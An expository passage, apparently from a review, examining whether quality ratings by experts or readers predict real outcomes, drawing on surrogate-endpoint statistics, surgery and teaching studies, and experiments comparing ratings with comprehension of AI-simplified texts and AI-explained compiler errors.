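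### Noisy scores and narrow ranges

The correlation that a study observes is usually smaller than the true one, because both measures contain noise. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of results).

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a study would find 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32.

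Noise in the ratings makes the clinic more likely to choose a worse leaflet, but averaging the scores of more raters reduces that noise. If one nurse's scores have a reliability of 0.6, the average of three such nurses' scores has a reliability of about 0.82, and the correlation in this example rises to 0.38. Noise in the patients' test makes the ratings look less useful than they are, but it doesn't change how much the chosen leaflet helps patients.

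A narrow range of ratings lowers the correlation further. If a study includes only some of the leaflets, chosen by their ratings, the correlation among them is

restricted r = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the standard deviation of the ratings in the smaller set divided by that in the full set. Dropping the lower-rated half makes u about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.33. Keeping only the top tenth makes u about 0.41 and leaves a correlation of 0.23. The nurses have not become worse judges. The differences that remain between the ratings are small, and everything else that affects patients varies as much as before.

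Evaluations of current AI text are often in this position. In the comparison of ChatGPT's leaflets with those of professional societies, for example, the average understandability scores quoted earlier were between 85% and 94%. A low correlation between ratings and results in such a set would be the relevant figure for a clinic choosing among polished drafts, but experts might still be able to tell a good leaflet from a terrible one.

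### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Because it takes years to see whether patients live longer, trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding standard for such measures. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. Finally, for patients with the same value of the surrogate, it should make no difference to the outcome which treatment they had:

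P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment.

For the clinic, Z is the system that wrote the leaflet, S is the nurses' rating and T is the patients' result. The condition requires that patients do equally well with equally rated leaflets, whichever system wrote them. The invented ratings fail this condition badly. Among leaflets rated 6, patients get 40% right with the one from system A and 70% with the one from system B. Real ratings are also unlikely to meet the condition exactly, because they would have to reflect every way in which a system affects patients, including whether they read to the end. Even if a study finds no remaining difference, it can't prove that there is none.

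In the late 1990s, Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs, also statisticians, took a more practical approach by separating two kinds of association. There is an *individual-level* association if, within a trial and allowing for treatment, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. There is a *trial-level* association if treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more. To estimate the trial-level association, researchers take the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then calculate how much of the variation in the outcome effects they can predict from the surrogate effects. They call this share R²(trial).

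The individual-level association corresponds to nurses ranking the leaflets from one system. The trial-level association corresponds to the clinic's question of whether a change in ratings predicts a change in results. To measure it, the clinic would record the change in the average rating and the change in patients' results each time it revised its instructions to the chatbot. The clinic could forecast the next change in results from ratings alone if R²(trial) were close to 1 over many revisions, but not if it were close to 0, even if the nurses ranked the leaflets within every version perfectly. Each revision gives only one pair of numbers, so few developers of AI tools could make this calculation today.

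A treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms, an effect that the surrogate did not capture.

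Switching from system B to system A in the invented table produces the same paradox. This could happen in practice if someone asked for more warnings and exceptions in every leaflet. Nurses could reasonably rate the text higher for completeness, while patients missed the instruction they needed.

### Persuasive messages

Health campaigns often ask people to rate how persuasive draft messages are. The raters are usually members of the intended audience and only sometimes experts, so this evidence is mostly about perceived quality. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages whose ratings and effects had both been measured. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Under the bivariate normal model, 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. O'Keefe also found an average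 rank correlation of −0.05 between ratings and effects across the messages in 35 studies.

Seth Noar and colleagues defended the ratings by combining six studies that showed people anti-smoking messages and followed them over time. People who rated the messages as more effective later had stronger intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and did more to quit (0.20). *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) had earlier reported an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes, after correcting for noise.

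O'Keefe replied that these correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may like every anti-smoking advert and then quit, while a committed smoker may dislike them all and keep smoking. Ratings and quitting would then be correlated even if none of the adverts had any effect. O'Keefe is right about the mathematics, since a correlation between people's scores puts no limit on how the messages' averages compare. His own figures do not rule out a weak link between ratings and effects, but it cannot be inferred from Noar's correlations.

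Measures of how messages change the audience predict results much better than ratings of the messages do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, an analysis of comparisons from 317 studies, reports that messages have very similar relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A campaign that cannot wait to see who quits smoking could therefore assign smokers to different messages and compare their intentions to quit afterwards. Intentions are still a surrogate for quitting, but a closer one than smokers' opinions of the advert. The clinic's equivalent would be a comprehension question.

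Professionals have not done much better than audiences. In *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) showed 96 pairs of print adverts to people with advertising experience. Both adverts in a pair were for the same product and brand, and a research firm had measured how many people could accurately describe each one a day after seeing it. The experienced judges picked the better-remembered advert 55.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% for novices. The experienced judges had expected to be right 85% of the time.

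Most of these judges were experts only in a loose sense. Armstrong and colleagues recruited 128 of the 144 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and required them only to say they had a year's experience in advertising. The other 16 worked in advertising at agencies or at Microsoft, and they were right 59.7% of the time.

Taking the majority vote across the 144 judges raised accuracy from 55.4% to 63.9%, or from a correlation of about 0.17 to 0.42 in the bivariate normal model. Each pair had about 29 votes, so much of the individual judges' noise cancelled out. A detailed rubric helped even more. Novices with about an hour's training scored the adverts against 195 principles of persuasion, and the combined scores of five raters picked the better-remembered advert in 74.5% of pairs. But Armstrong had compiled the principles himself and had earlier checked 40 of them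 against adverts from the same series of books, so the result needs to be confirmed on new adverts. It also covers only how well people remembered the adverts, which is a proxy for how well the adverts sell.

Political professionals also struggled to predict which messages would persuade people. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), researchers measured the effects of 172 campaign messages by randomly assigning 23,167 people to read some of them or none. They asked 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict those effects. The professionals barely beat chance and were not meaningfully better than laypeople. Neither experience nor knowledge of the issue improved their predictions.

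Some of this failure may come from the messages and the measurements. All the messages came from real political communication, so the worst ideas had probably been dropped already. The study had 67,215 responses but fewer than 400 per message, which makes small shifts in opinion hard to measure. Even good judges would seem mediocre if the messages differed little in effectiveness and the measurements were imprecise.

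Experts can also predict results better than laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about wearing masks more accurately than laypeople did. The predictions correlated with the measured effects, but every group overestimated them. A forecast can therefore help someone choose a message but still mislead them about whether the campaign is worth running.

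### Lessons rated by observers

The Measures of Effective Teaching project collected data in six US school districts from 2009 to 2011. Trained raters, most of whom had taught, scored videos of lessons. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) compares scores from five rubrics with teachers' *value-added* scores, which estimate how much a teacher adds to students' test results after allowing for the students' earlier results and background.

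Gill and colleagues found that all seven aspects of teaching they could test were modestly related to value-added, and that classroom management had the strongest and most consistent link. In maths, the correlations between rubric scores and test gains ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, or from 0.12 to 0.34 after correcting for noise in the gains. At a correlation of 0.34, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the larger gains about 61% of the time.

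Here the teacher is the system and each lesson is an output, so the correlations are at the system level. They may also be partly due to the students, since a well-prepared class may both lead an observer to score the lesson higher and do better on tests. Rachel Garrett and Matthew Steinberg examined this using the part of the project that randomly assigned classes to teachers. They found that the strong association between scores on one of the rubrics and achievement was largely due to which students each teacher had, according to the Shanker Institute's *Student Sorting And Teacher Classroom Observations*.

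An evaluation of AI leaflets could have the same problem. Leaflets on easy topics may get both higher ratings and better results, so a system given more easy topics would score well on both. Giving every system the same topics prevents this.

The link between ratings and results may also differ between groups of users. Walkington and Marder (2013) studied ratings of 982 videos of maths lessons and were surprised to find that the features associated with the largest gains in sixth grade were associated with the smallest in fifth. The children were only a year apart, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. If it is real, raters would need to know which grade a lesson was for before their scores could predict results.

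### Surgeons rated by surgeons

The best-known case of expert ratings predicting results comes from obesity surgery. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5.

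The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The data covered 10,343 patients, so a surgeon's rating on one operation was associated with outcomes across hundreds of that surgeon's patients.

Almost everything favoured a strong correlation between the ratings of surgeons and their patients' results. Averaging ten or more raters removed much of the noise in the ratings, having hundreds of patients per surgeon removed much of the noise in the results, and the surgeons' scores varied widely. The raters also watched the actions that help or injure the patient, whereas nurses rating a leaflet do not. The success of surgical ratings is therefore only limited evidence that ratings of AI text predict results.

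The study also doesn't prove that skill caused the whole difference, because nobody assigned patients to surgeons at random. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019), a study of another operation for obesity, found that the top-rated surgeons performed it about three times as often as the lowest-rated. Their hospitals and teams may have had more practice too. The cause matters little for prediction alone, because a patient who chooses a highly rated surgeon benefits either way, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that wants to know whether training that raises ratings will reduce complications.

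The ratings predicted some outcomes but not others. *Video ratings of surgical skill and late outcomes of bariatric surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) compared patients of 20 Michigan surgeons a year after gastric bypass. Patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, and patients of the bottom quarter had lost 68.5%. Diabetes had gone away more often in the bottom group (78.8% against 72.8%). A surgeon's skill affects whether a join leaks, but a patient's weight a year later depends on many other things.

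The ratings did not predict results well for a related operation either. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) used ratings of gastric bypass videos to predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach. The complication rate was 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. In the 2019 study, raters watched videos of the sleeve operation itself, but their scores still did not correlate with the overall complication rate. The top-rated surgeons did have fewer of some specific problems, with repeat operations in 0.24% of their patients, compared with 0.92% for lower-rated surgeons.

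*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 12 studies that compared ratings of keyhole surgery videos with patients' results, and found a positive association in 11. That count overstates the evidence, because most of the studies tested several outcomes and some found a link with only one. In one of the 11, higher ratings for certain steps of the sleeve operation were associated with more leaks. Still, the links were mostly in the expected direction, which is a better record than people have when rating adverts.

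In robotic surgery the results are mixed. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of Michigan surgeons who remove part of a kidney, reports that patients of higher-rated surgeons lost less blood, had shorter hospital stays and were readmitted less often. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found no such link in 164 operations on the stomach, oesophagus, liver and pancreas, although at least two trained experts rated each video.

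Unlike the Michigan bypass study, this study tested prediction at the output level, using each rating to predict one patient's outcome. The ratings also varied little, averaging 19.9 on a scale from 5 to 25, with a standard deviation of 0.86. The estimated effect of one extra point on the odds of a complication ranged from a 19% reduction to an 84% increase, so the data are consistent with either a useful link or no link. Favazza and colleagues also adjusted for how long each operation took, and higher-rated operations tended to be shorter. If skilled surgeons avoid complications partly by working faster, that adjustment removed some of the effect they were looking for.

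## Simplified text: quality ratings and reading comprehension

Several recent studies have collected both quality ratings and comprehension scores for AI-written *plain-language summaries*, which are short accounts of research papers for readers without training in the field. Lay readers gave the ratings, so the results are about quality as lay readers perceive it. Studies that recruit clinicians or teachers as raters tend to collect their opinions without testing readers' comprehension.

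### Equal ratings, unequal comprehension

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written summaries. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write six more for each abstract, using a different prompt each time. One prompt set no particular goal, four each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four.

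Guo and colleagues recruited 150 readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, excluding anyone with medical training or graduate-level biology. A reader saw one version of a summary, without knowing its source, and answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. The reader then rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. Next, the summary disappeared and the reader wrote down whatever they remembered. Finally, the reader compared the summary with the original abstract and rated its informativeness, its faithfulness and whether it added useful background.

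The ratings differed little between versions. No GPT-4 version scored significantly higher than the human summaries on any scale, and only one scored significantly lower, on the background scale. The GPT-4 summaries written for simplicity got the lowest simplicity ratings. Despite the similar ratings, readers answered significantly more questions correctly with the human summaries. Recall did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion describes it as better with the human summaries.

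At the system level, perceived quality did not predict comprehension. An editor who relied on these ratings would have concluded that GPT-4 wrote as clearly as people did, but readers understood the human summaries better. It is unclear why. The human summaries were the shortest, which may have made the answers easier to find. Llama 3, another language model, generated the questions, and Guo and colleagues checked them by hand but do not say which text it used. If it used the human summaries, the questions would have favoured them.

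Guo and colleagues collected 1,750 responses and kept the 1,346 that were complete. For a stricter analysis, they also dropped readers who failed an attention question or whose time fell outside the middle half of all times, which left 459 responses. The time rule alone removes about half of any dataset, including slow and careful readers, who tended to score higher in this study.

The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 responses. Careless answers mostly add noise, so they are unlikely to have created the difference in comprehension, but they could have hidden a real difference in the ratings.

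### Higher ratings still went with better answers

Guo and colleagues also checked whether a reader who rated a summary highly tended to answer more of its questions correctly. They used a model of roughly this form:

share correct = reader's baseline + abstract's baseline + b × rating.

The baselines account for some readers doing better than others and some abstracts being easier. In the stricter dataset, all five ratings were significant predictors, with b ranging from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness. Ratings were measured in standard deviations, so a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with four or five percentage points more correct answers. With three questions per summary, that is one extra correct answer for every seven to nine summaries. In the full dataset, b was slightly smaller, ranging from 0.026 to 0.040.

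This is compatible with the ratings' failure to predict comprehension at the system level, partly because the link between ratings and accuracy is so weak. If readers had rated the human summaries a tenth of a standard deviation higher than GPT-4's, the model would predict a gain of only half a percentage point in accuracy. The ratings did not capture whatever else made the human summaries easier to understand.

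As with the smokers who rated adverts, part of the link may come from the readers rather than the texts. The baselines account for lasting differences between people, but not for how attentive someone was while reading a particular summary. The order of the tasks may also have strengthened the link, because readers answered the questions before they rated the summaries. Someone who had just struggled with the questions had good reason to give the summary a lower rating, whereas an expert who rates a text in advance has no experience of answering the questions to draw on.

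Readers also judged their own knowledge poorly. Those who called themselves experts on a topic answered the fewest questions correctly and tended to spend less time on the task.

### Personalised summaries improved both

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse. Fifty lay readers each read six summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions. The reviews' authors or editors had written the first three. For each of the other three, readers asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Medical annotators selected four comprehension questions for each abstract, so the maximum score for each kind of summary was 12.

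Readers averaged 9.03 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Ratings also rose on all nine scales, by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale. The largest increase was for how well the summary explained unfamiliar concepts.

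Comprehension scores were also higher for the kind of summary with the higher ratings. Among individual readers, however, ratings and comprehension were barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.08. Chan and colleagues suggest that perceived quality does not reflect actual understanding, but their sample of 50 readers is too small to be sure. With that many readers, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.35.

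It is also unclear what improved comprehension. The expert-written summaries always came first, so practice may have helped readers with the personalised ones. Chan and colleagues chose this order because people might otherwise have learned skills from talking to the chatbot and used them on the expert-written summaries. They found no steady improvement over the first three summaries, but acknowledge that they can't rule out practice or fatigue. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398. Readers saw them only after discussing the abstract with a chatbot, typically sending three or four messages, and that conversation could account for most of the improvement.

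### Why the two studies show opposite patterns

The correlation in Chan and colleagues' study is across people, who use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana gives a 3 to summaries she half understands and a 4 to those she fully understands, while Ben gives a 4 and a 5. Each person's ratings follow their understanding perfectly. But if Ana fully understands more summaries than Ben, she may score higher on the test even though her average rating is lower.

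Guo and colleagues' model gives each reader a separate baseline, which removes much of this problem. Chan and colleagues could run a similar analysis, since each of their readers rated six summaries. If ratings then correlated with comprehension, the two studies would largely agree about individual readers.

Chan and colleagues' test was also fairly easy. Ten of the 50 readers got full marks with the personalised summaries, and average ratings for those summaries were all above 4 out of 5. Such narrow ranges would have lowered the correlation.

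The two studies' averages may have followed different patterns because they changed different things for readers. Guo and colleagues compared finished human and AI texts based on the same abstracts, and readers apparently did not notice what made the human texts clearer. Chan and colleagues let readers ask about what they did not understand and gave them a shorter text that addressed their questions. Readers could easily notice this help, which could plausibly have improved their scores too. GPT-5.2 is also much newer than GPT-4, so Guo and colleagues' result is weak evidence of how well current models write.

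### Simplified science, finance and law

A much larger study avoids some of these problems. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to simplify 31 difficult texts while losing as little information as possible. The researchers wrote two questions per text without seeing the simplified versions, so they could not tailor the questions to Gemini's wording. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the rewrites or both, and let only some look back at the text while answering.

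Among people who could look back at the text, accuracy rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the rewrites, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who could not look back scored lower with both versions but gained about as much from simplification.

Most of the benefit came from medical research papers, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The gains were 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The largest gain on any question was 38 points, on one about a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The rewrite explained both conditions and stated plainly that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

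Nobody rated the quality of the texts, but readers did rate their confidence in each answer and how easy the questions were. On five-point scales, confidence rose by 0.24 points and ease by 0.33. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature. Guidroz and colleagues show accuracy for those two subjects only in a chart, but a rough calculation from the overall average and the other four subjects suggests that it fell by about two points. A drop that small could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain to match the extra confidence. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

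Comprehension and perceived quality improved together in a study of US Supreme Court decisions. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise 15 cases at a reading level suitable for 12- and 13-year-olds. A legal professional read all the summaries and was satisfied with them. The researchers then recruited 120 people, half of them without a college degree, and had each read about five cases. For each case, they randomly assigned the reader either GPT-4's summary or one written by legal professionals for the website Justia.

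Readers of GPT-4's summaries identified the court's decision correctly about 80% of the time, roughly 11 percentage points more often than readers of the Justia summaries. They were also more likely to say that the summary was clear, that it had the right amount of detail, and that they would send it to a friend. People without a college degree preferred GPT-4's summaries by a wider margin.

The test was narrow, though. Almost everyone could identify the area of law, so the comparison depends on a single question with two possible answers. That question may also have favoured GPT-4's summaries, because Ash and colleagues had told the model to write persuasively in favour of the court's conclusion, which makes the direction of a decision easy to identify. Readers might have done worse on questions about a ruling's limits or reasoning. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that simplification can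 lose nuances that lawyers consider important.

### When simplification does not help

Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, gave second-language readers an original passage, a version simplified by human experts, or a version simplified by AI. Neither simplified version was easier to understand than the original once Murphy Odo controlled for readers' familiarity with the topic.

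This adjustment matters because someone who already knows a subject can answer questions without understanding the text. If more such readers happen to get the simplified version, it will seem clearer than it is. Murphy Odo's finding does not prove that simplification has no effect. According to *Automatic text simplification* (2022), in an earlier study by the same researcher, automatic simplification helped second-language readers above a certain level of proficiency.

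The experts who simplified the passage had to judge what would make it easier, which is close to what a rater does. In this case, their judgement did not clearly help readers.

Results can also depend on how researchers score comprehension. In an experiment by Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues (2022, *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*), a health educator simplified four medical texts using suggestions from an editing program. The 45 readers in the analysis found the simplified texts easier and did better on several of the multiple-choice questions. They also wrote down what they remembered. The educator scored these answers without knowing which version people had read and found no improvement, but automatic measures of how closely the answers matched the text showed an improvement.

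### Clinicians and patients rate the same texts

Two recent medical studies had both professionals and lay people rate the same kinds of text. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) started with 64 German reports on older patients at a clinic for people at risk of falling. Two doctors and Google's Gemma 3 model each produced simplified versions. A geriatrician, a sports scientist who worked in geriatric care, and 64 people aged 65 to 91 with no medical training rated the versions without knowing who or what had written them.

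*Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared published expert answers to questions about childhood asthma with GPT-4o's answers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 243 medical professionals and 276 family members of children with asthma to rate one kind of answer.

| Raters | Human-written | AI-written | Significant difference? |
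|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinic reports, scored from 4 to 20* | | | |
| 64 older adults | 15.0 | 17.3 | Yes |
| Sports scientist | 16.8 | 17.9 | Yes |
| Geriatrician | 14.5 | 13.9 | No |
| *Asthma answers, scored from 19 to 95* | | | |
| 243 medical professionals | 73.0 | 76.2 | No |
| 276 family members | 64.2 | 68.8 | No |

In the study of clinic reports, the apparent disagreement between the geriatrician and the older adults may partly reflect the different questions they answered. The professionals rated completeness and correctness, while the older adults rated how appropriate and how positive the content was. Both groups rated clarity and language, and on those items the geriatrician also favoured the AI versions, though not significantly. The preference for the doctors' versions was clearest on completeness, which both professionals rated significantly higher in those versions. The doctors'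 versions were also longer, at about 2,500 characters compared with 1,500.

The older adults did not rate completeness, and they would have had difficulty judging it because they had not written the reports and had no medical training. If the AI left out an instruction that a patient needed, the professionals' ratings would be the better warning. If it left out only details that patients would ignore, the shorter text might work better. Reimann and colleagues did not test what readers understood or did afterwards, so their data cannot show which was the case.

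In the asthma study, professionals gave scores about eight points higher than families did, but both groups ranked GPT-4o's original answers first, a version it had simplified further second, and the published answers last. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the differences between the answers depended on who was rating. The professionals' scores therefore overestimated how much families would like the answers, but were a reasonable guide to which they would like best. The differences between the answers were small. About 85% of the family members had at least a bachelor's degree, so the result may not hold for families with less education. This study didn't test comprehension either.

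Professionals and lay people can also disagree because they notice different things. In *Evaluating Readability of LLM-Simplified Texts Using Human Judgments and Automated Metrics*, Ichidate, Dai and Ogata (2026) had two native English-speaking experts rate eight texts and their Gemini-simplified versions for use by language learners. The experts generally considered the simplified versions more suitable, especially in vocabulary and sentence structure.

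Sixteen Japanese engineering students then read either original or simplified texts for an hour. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. For sentence structure, both groups gave an average of 3.25 out of 5. For rare vocabulary, readers of the simplified texts gave 3.13 and readers of the originals 2.38, but with eight students in each group, even this large difference could be due to chance. Each student saw only one kind of text, so they had less basis for comparison than the experts, who could see both. Ichidate and colleagues did not test comprehension, so the students may have understood the simplified texts better without noticing the simpler grammar.

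Opinions are also the main evidence on simplified radiology reports. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, mainly covers ratings by 387 lay people and 121 clinicians, along with scores from readability formulas. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, did measure patients' understanding, and found it was significantly better with an AI-simplified report than with the radiologist's original.

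Some researchers have begun to compare expert judgements with what lay readers understand from the same text. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tanaka and colleagues of GPT's advice on whether to go to an emergency department. They cite it as evidence that lay readers can misinterpret advice even when experts judge it accurate. If so, an expert's approval of the facts would be weak evidence that patients know what to do.

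### Readability formulas

Readability formulas cost less than any rater, but they track readers' impressions of a text more closely than their understanding of it. *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) tested four formulas on health texts ranging from Simple Wikipedia to medical journal articles. Of the 487 participants, 274 read texts and the rest listened to recordings.

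Scores on the SMOG index, which estimates difficulty mainly from the number of long words, had a correlation of 0.33 with how hard readers said a text was, but only 0.01 with correct answers. None of the other three readability formulas correlated significantly with correct answers either.

The results for recall were less clear. The paper's abstract describes the formulas as unrelated to recall, but its results include a correlation of −0.34 between SMOG scores and how closely people's recall matched the text. People tended to reproduce less of the texts that were harder by this index. Longer texts also had lower recall, so the index may partly reflect other differences between the sources.

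Readers' own ratings of difficulty were also a poor guide to their comprehension in this study. Readers rated journal articles as harder than lay summaries from the same publisher (2.59 against 1.76 on a five-point scale), yet answered 76% of questions correctly for the articles and 72% for the summaries. ChatGPT wrote separate questions for each text, so the questions about the articles may have been easier.

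Readability formulas can misjudge which text is easier. In Guo and colleagues' study, the formulas rated every GPT-4 version as easier to read than the human summaries, but readers did better with the human summaries. When a health educator in Leroy and colleagues' study simplified a text about pemphigus, a skin disease, its Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 12.3 to 14.2. In the court study, however, the Flesch scale rated GPT-4's summaries as easier than Justia's (65 versus 30), and readers did better with GPT-4's. A gap that large may mean more than a difference of one or two grades.

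### Automatic text metrics

Developers also use automatic metrics that compare a generated text with a reference or estimate how coherent it is. Guo and colleagues tested ten of these metrics in the same way as the readers' ratings. The table shows a selection of the metrics and ratings, with the change in the share of correct answers associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Predictor | Stricter data (459 responses) | All complete data (1,346 responses) |
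|---|---|---|
| *Readers' ratings* | | |
| Faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Background | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Simplicity | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| *Automatic metrics* | | |
| QAEval | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Sentence-to-sentence coherence | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| LENS | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ROUGE | −0.001 | 0.017 |
| SARI | −0.016 | −0.003 |

ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text, predicted nothing in the stricter data and very little in the full set. SARI, a metric designed for simplified text, did no better. In Belz and Gatt's 2008 experiments with object descriptions, similarity of wording also predicted readers' performance poorly.

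QAEval was the only automatic metric that significantly predicted comprehension in the stricter data, and it did about as well as the readers' ratings. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a question-answering program can find the answers in the summary, so it resembles the test that readers took. LENS, which was trained on people's preferences between simplified texts, had almost no relation to comprehension. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the study does not establish that QAEval is the better predictor. If it is, a metric that works like a comprehension test would be more useful to editors than one trained on preferences.

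## Hints, feedback and tutoring: teaching quality and student results

A hint has to get a student to do something, such as correct a program or an equation, whereas a plain-language summary only has to be understood. Ideally, the hint also leaves the student better able to solve the next problem alone. Tutoring software allows unusually close comparisons between ratings and results because teachers can judge a hint and the software can record what the student does next.

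### Error messages that experts judged accurate

A *compiler* has to translate most programs into instructions for the computer before they can run. If it finds an error, it stops and reports the problem in terse technical language that has frustrated beginners for decades. In the early 2020s, researchers asked language models to explain these messages. Expert programmers checked the explanations and judged GPT-4's more accurate than those of earlier models.

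Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, then tested GPT-4's explanations on 106 first-year students at a European university. Each student had to fix six short C programs. Two programs came with the compiler's own message, two with GPT-4's explanation, and two with a message that Santos had written by hand before seeing GPT-4's versions. The order was random.

In one program, a line tries to define the constant pi with the word "#const", but C requires "#define". The three messages for this fault looked roughly like this:

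- The compiler's message is a single line that gives the position of the fault and calls "#const" an invalid preprocessing directive.
- The handwritten message states that "#const" isn't valid, shows the faulty line, suggests "#define" and shows the corrected line.
- GPT-4's message repeats the compiler's line, explains in two paragraphs what such directives are and how to define constants, and then prints the whole corrected program with a comment on the change.

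The table compares the median time students took to fix each program. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Fault | Handwritten compared with compiler | GPT-4 compared with compiler | Handwritten significantly faster than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "#const" instead of "#define" | 44 s faster* | 5 s faster | Yes |
| Reserved word as a name | 63 s faster* | 29 s faster* | Yes |
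| Missing parameter | 1 s faster | 15 s slower* | No |
| Missing curly brace | 122 s faster* | 51 s faster | Yes |
| New value for a constant | 53 s faster* | 6 s faster | Yes |
| Two sides of an assignment swapped | No significant difference | No significant difference | No |

GPT-4's explanations beat the compiler's messages on one program and did worse on another. The handwritten messages beat both on four. (Santos and Becker's conclusion counts five wins over GPT-4, but their tests show four.)

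Students still preferred GPT-4's messages to the compiler's. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated GPT-4's 0.69 points higher than the compiler's and the handwritten ones 1.27 points higher. So they were right about which messages were best. The times give less support to their preference for GPT-4 over the compiler, but do not refute it. The median time was shorter with GPT-4's messages for four of the five programs with figures, but with only 27 to 44 students per message type and program, even a 51-second gain was not significant. The times also leave out students who gave up on a program, which happened ten times with the compiler's messages, three times with GPT-4's and never with the handwritten ones. The paper's subtitle calls AI-enhanced messages "ineffective in practice", which is a stronger claim than these results justify.

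GPT-4 suggested essentially the same fix as Santos for every program and made no major technical errors. An expert who scored only accuracy would have given both sets of messages full marks, so accuracy ratings could not have predicted the difference. An expert asked which message would help a beginner more might have predicted it. Santos's messages reflected one expert's judgment of what would help beginners, and they worked well. But Santos also prepared the faulty programs, which may have made it easier to write messages that fitted them. Some students may also have read only the compiler's line at the top of GPT-4's message.

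### Hints that helped after they had gone

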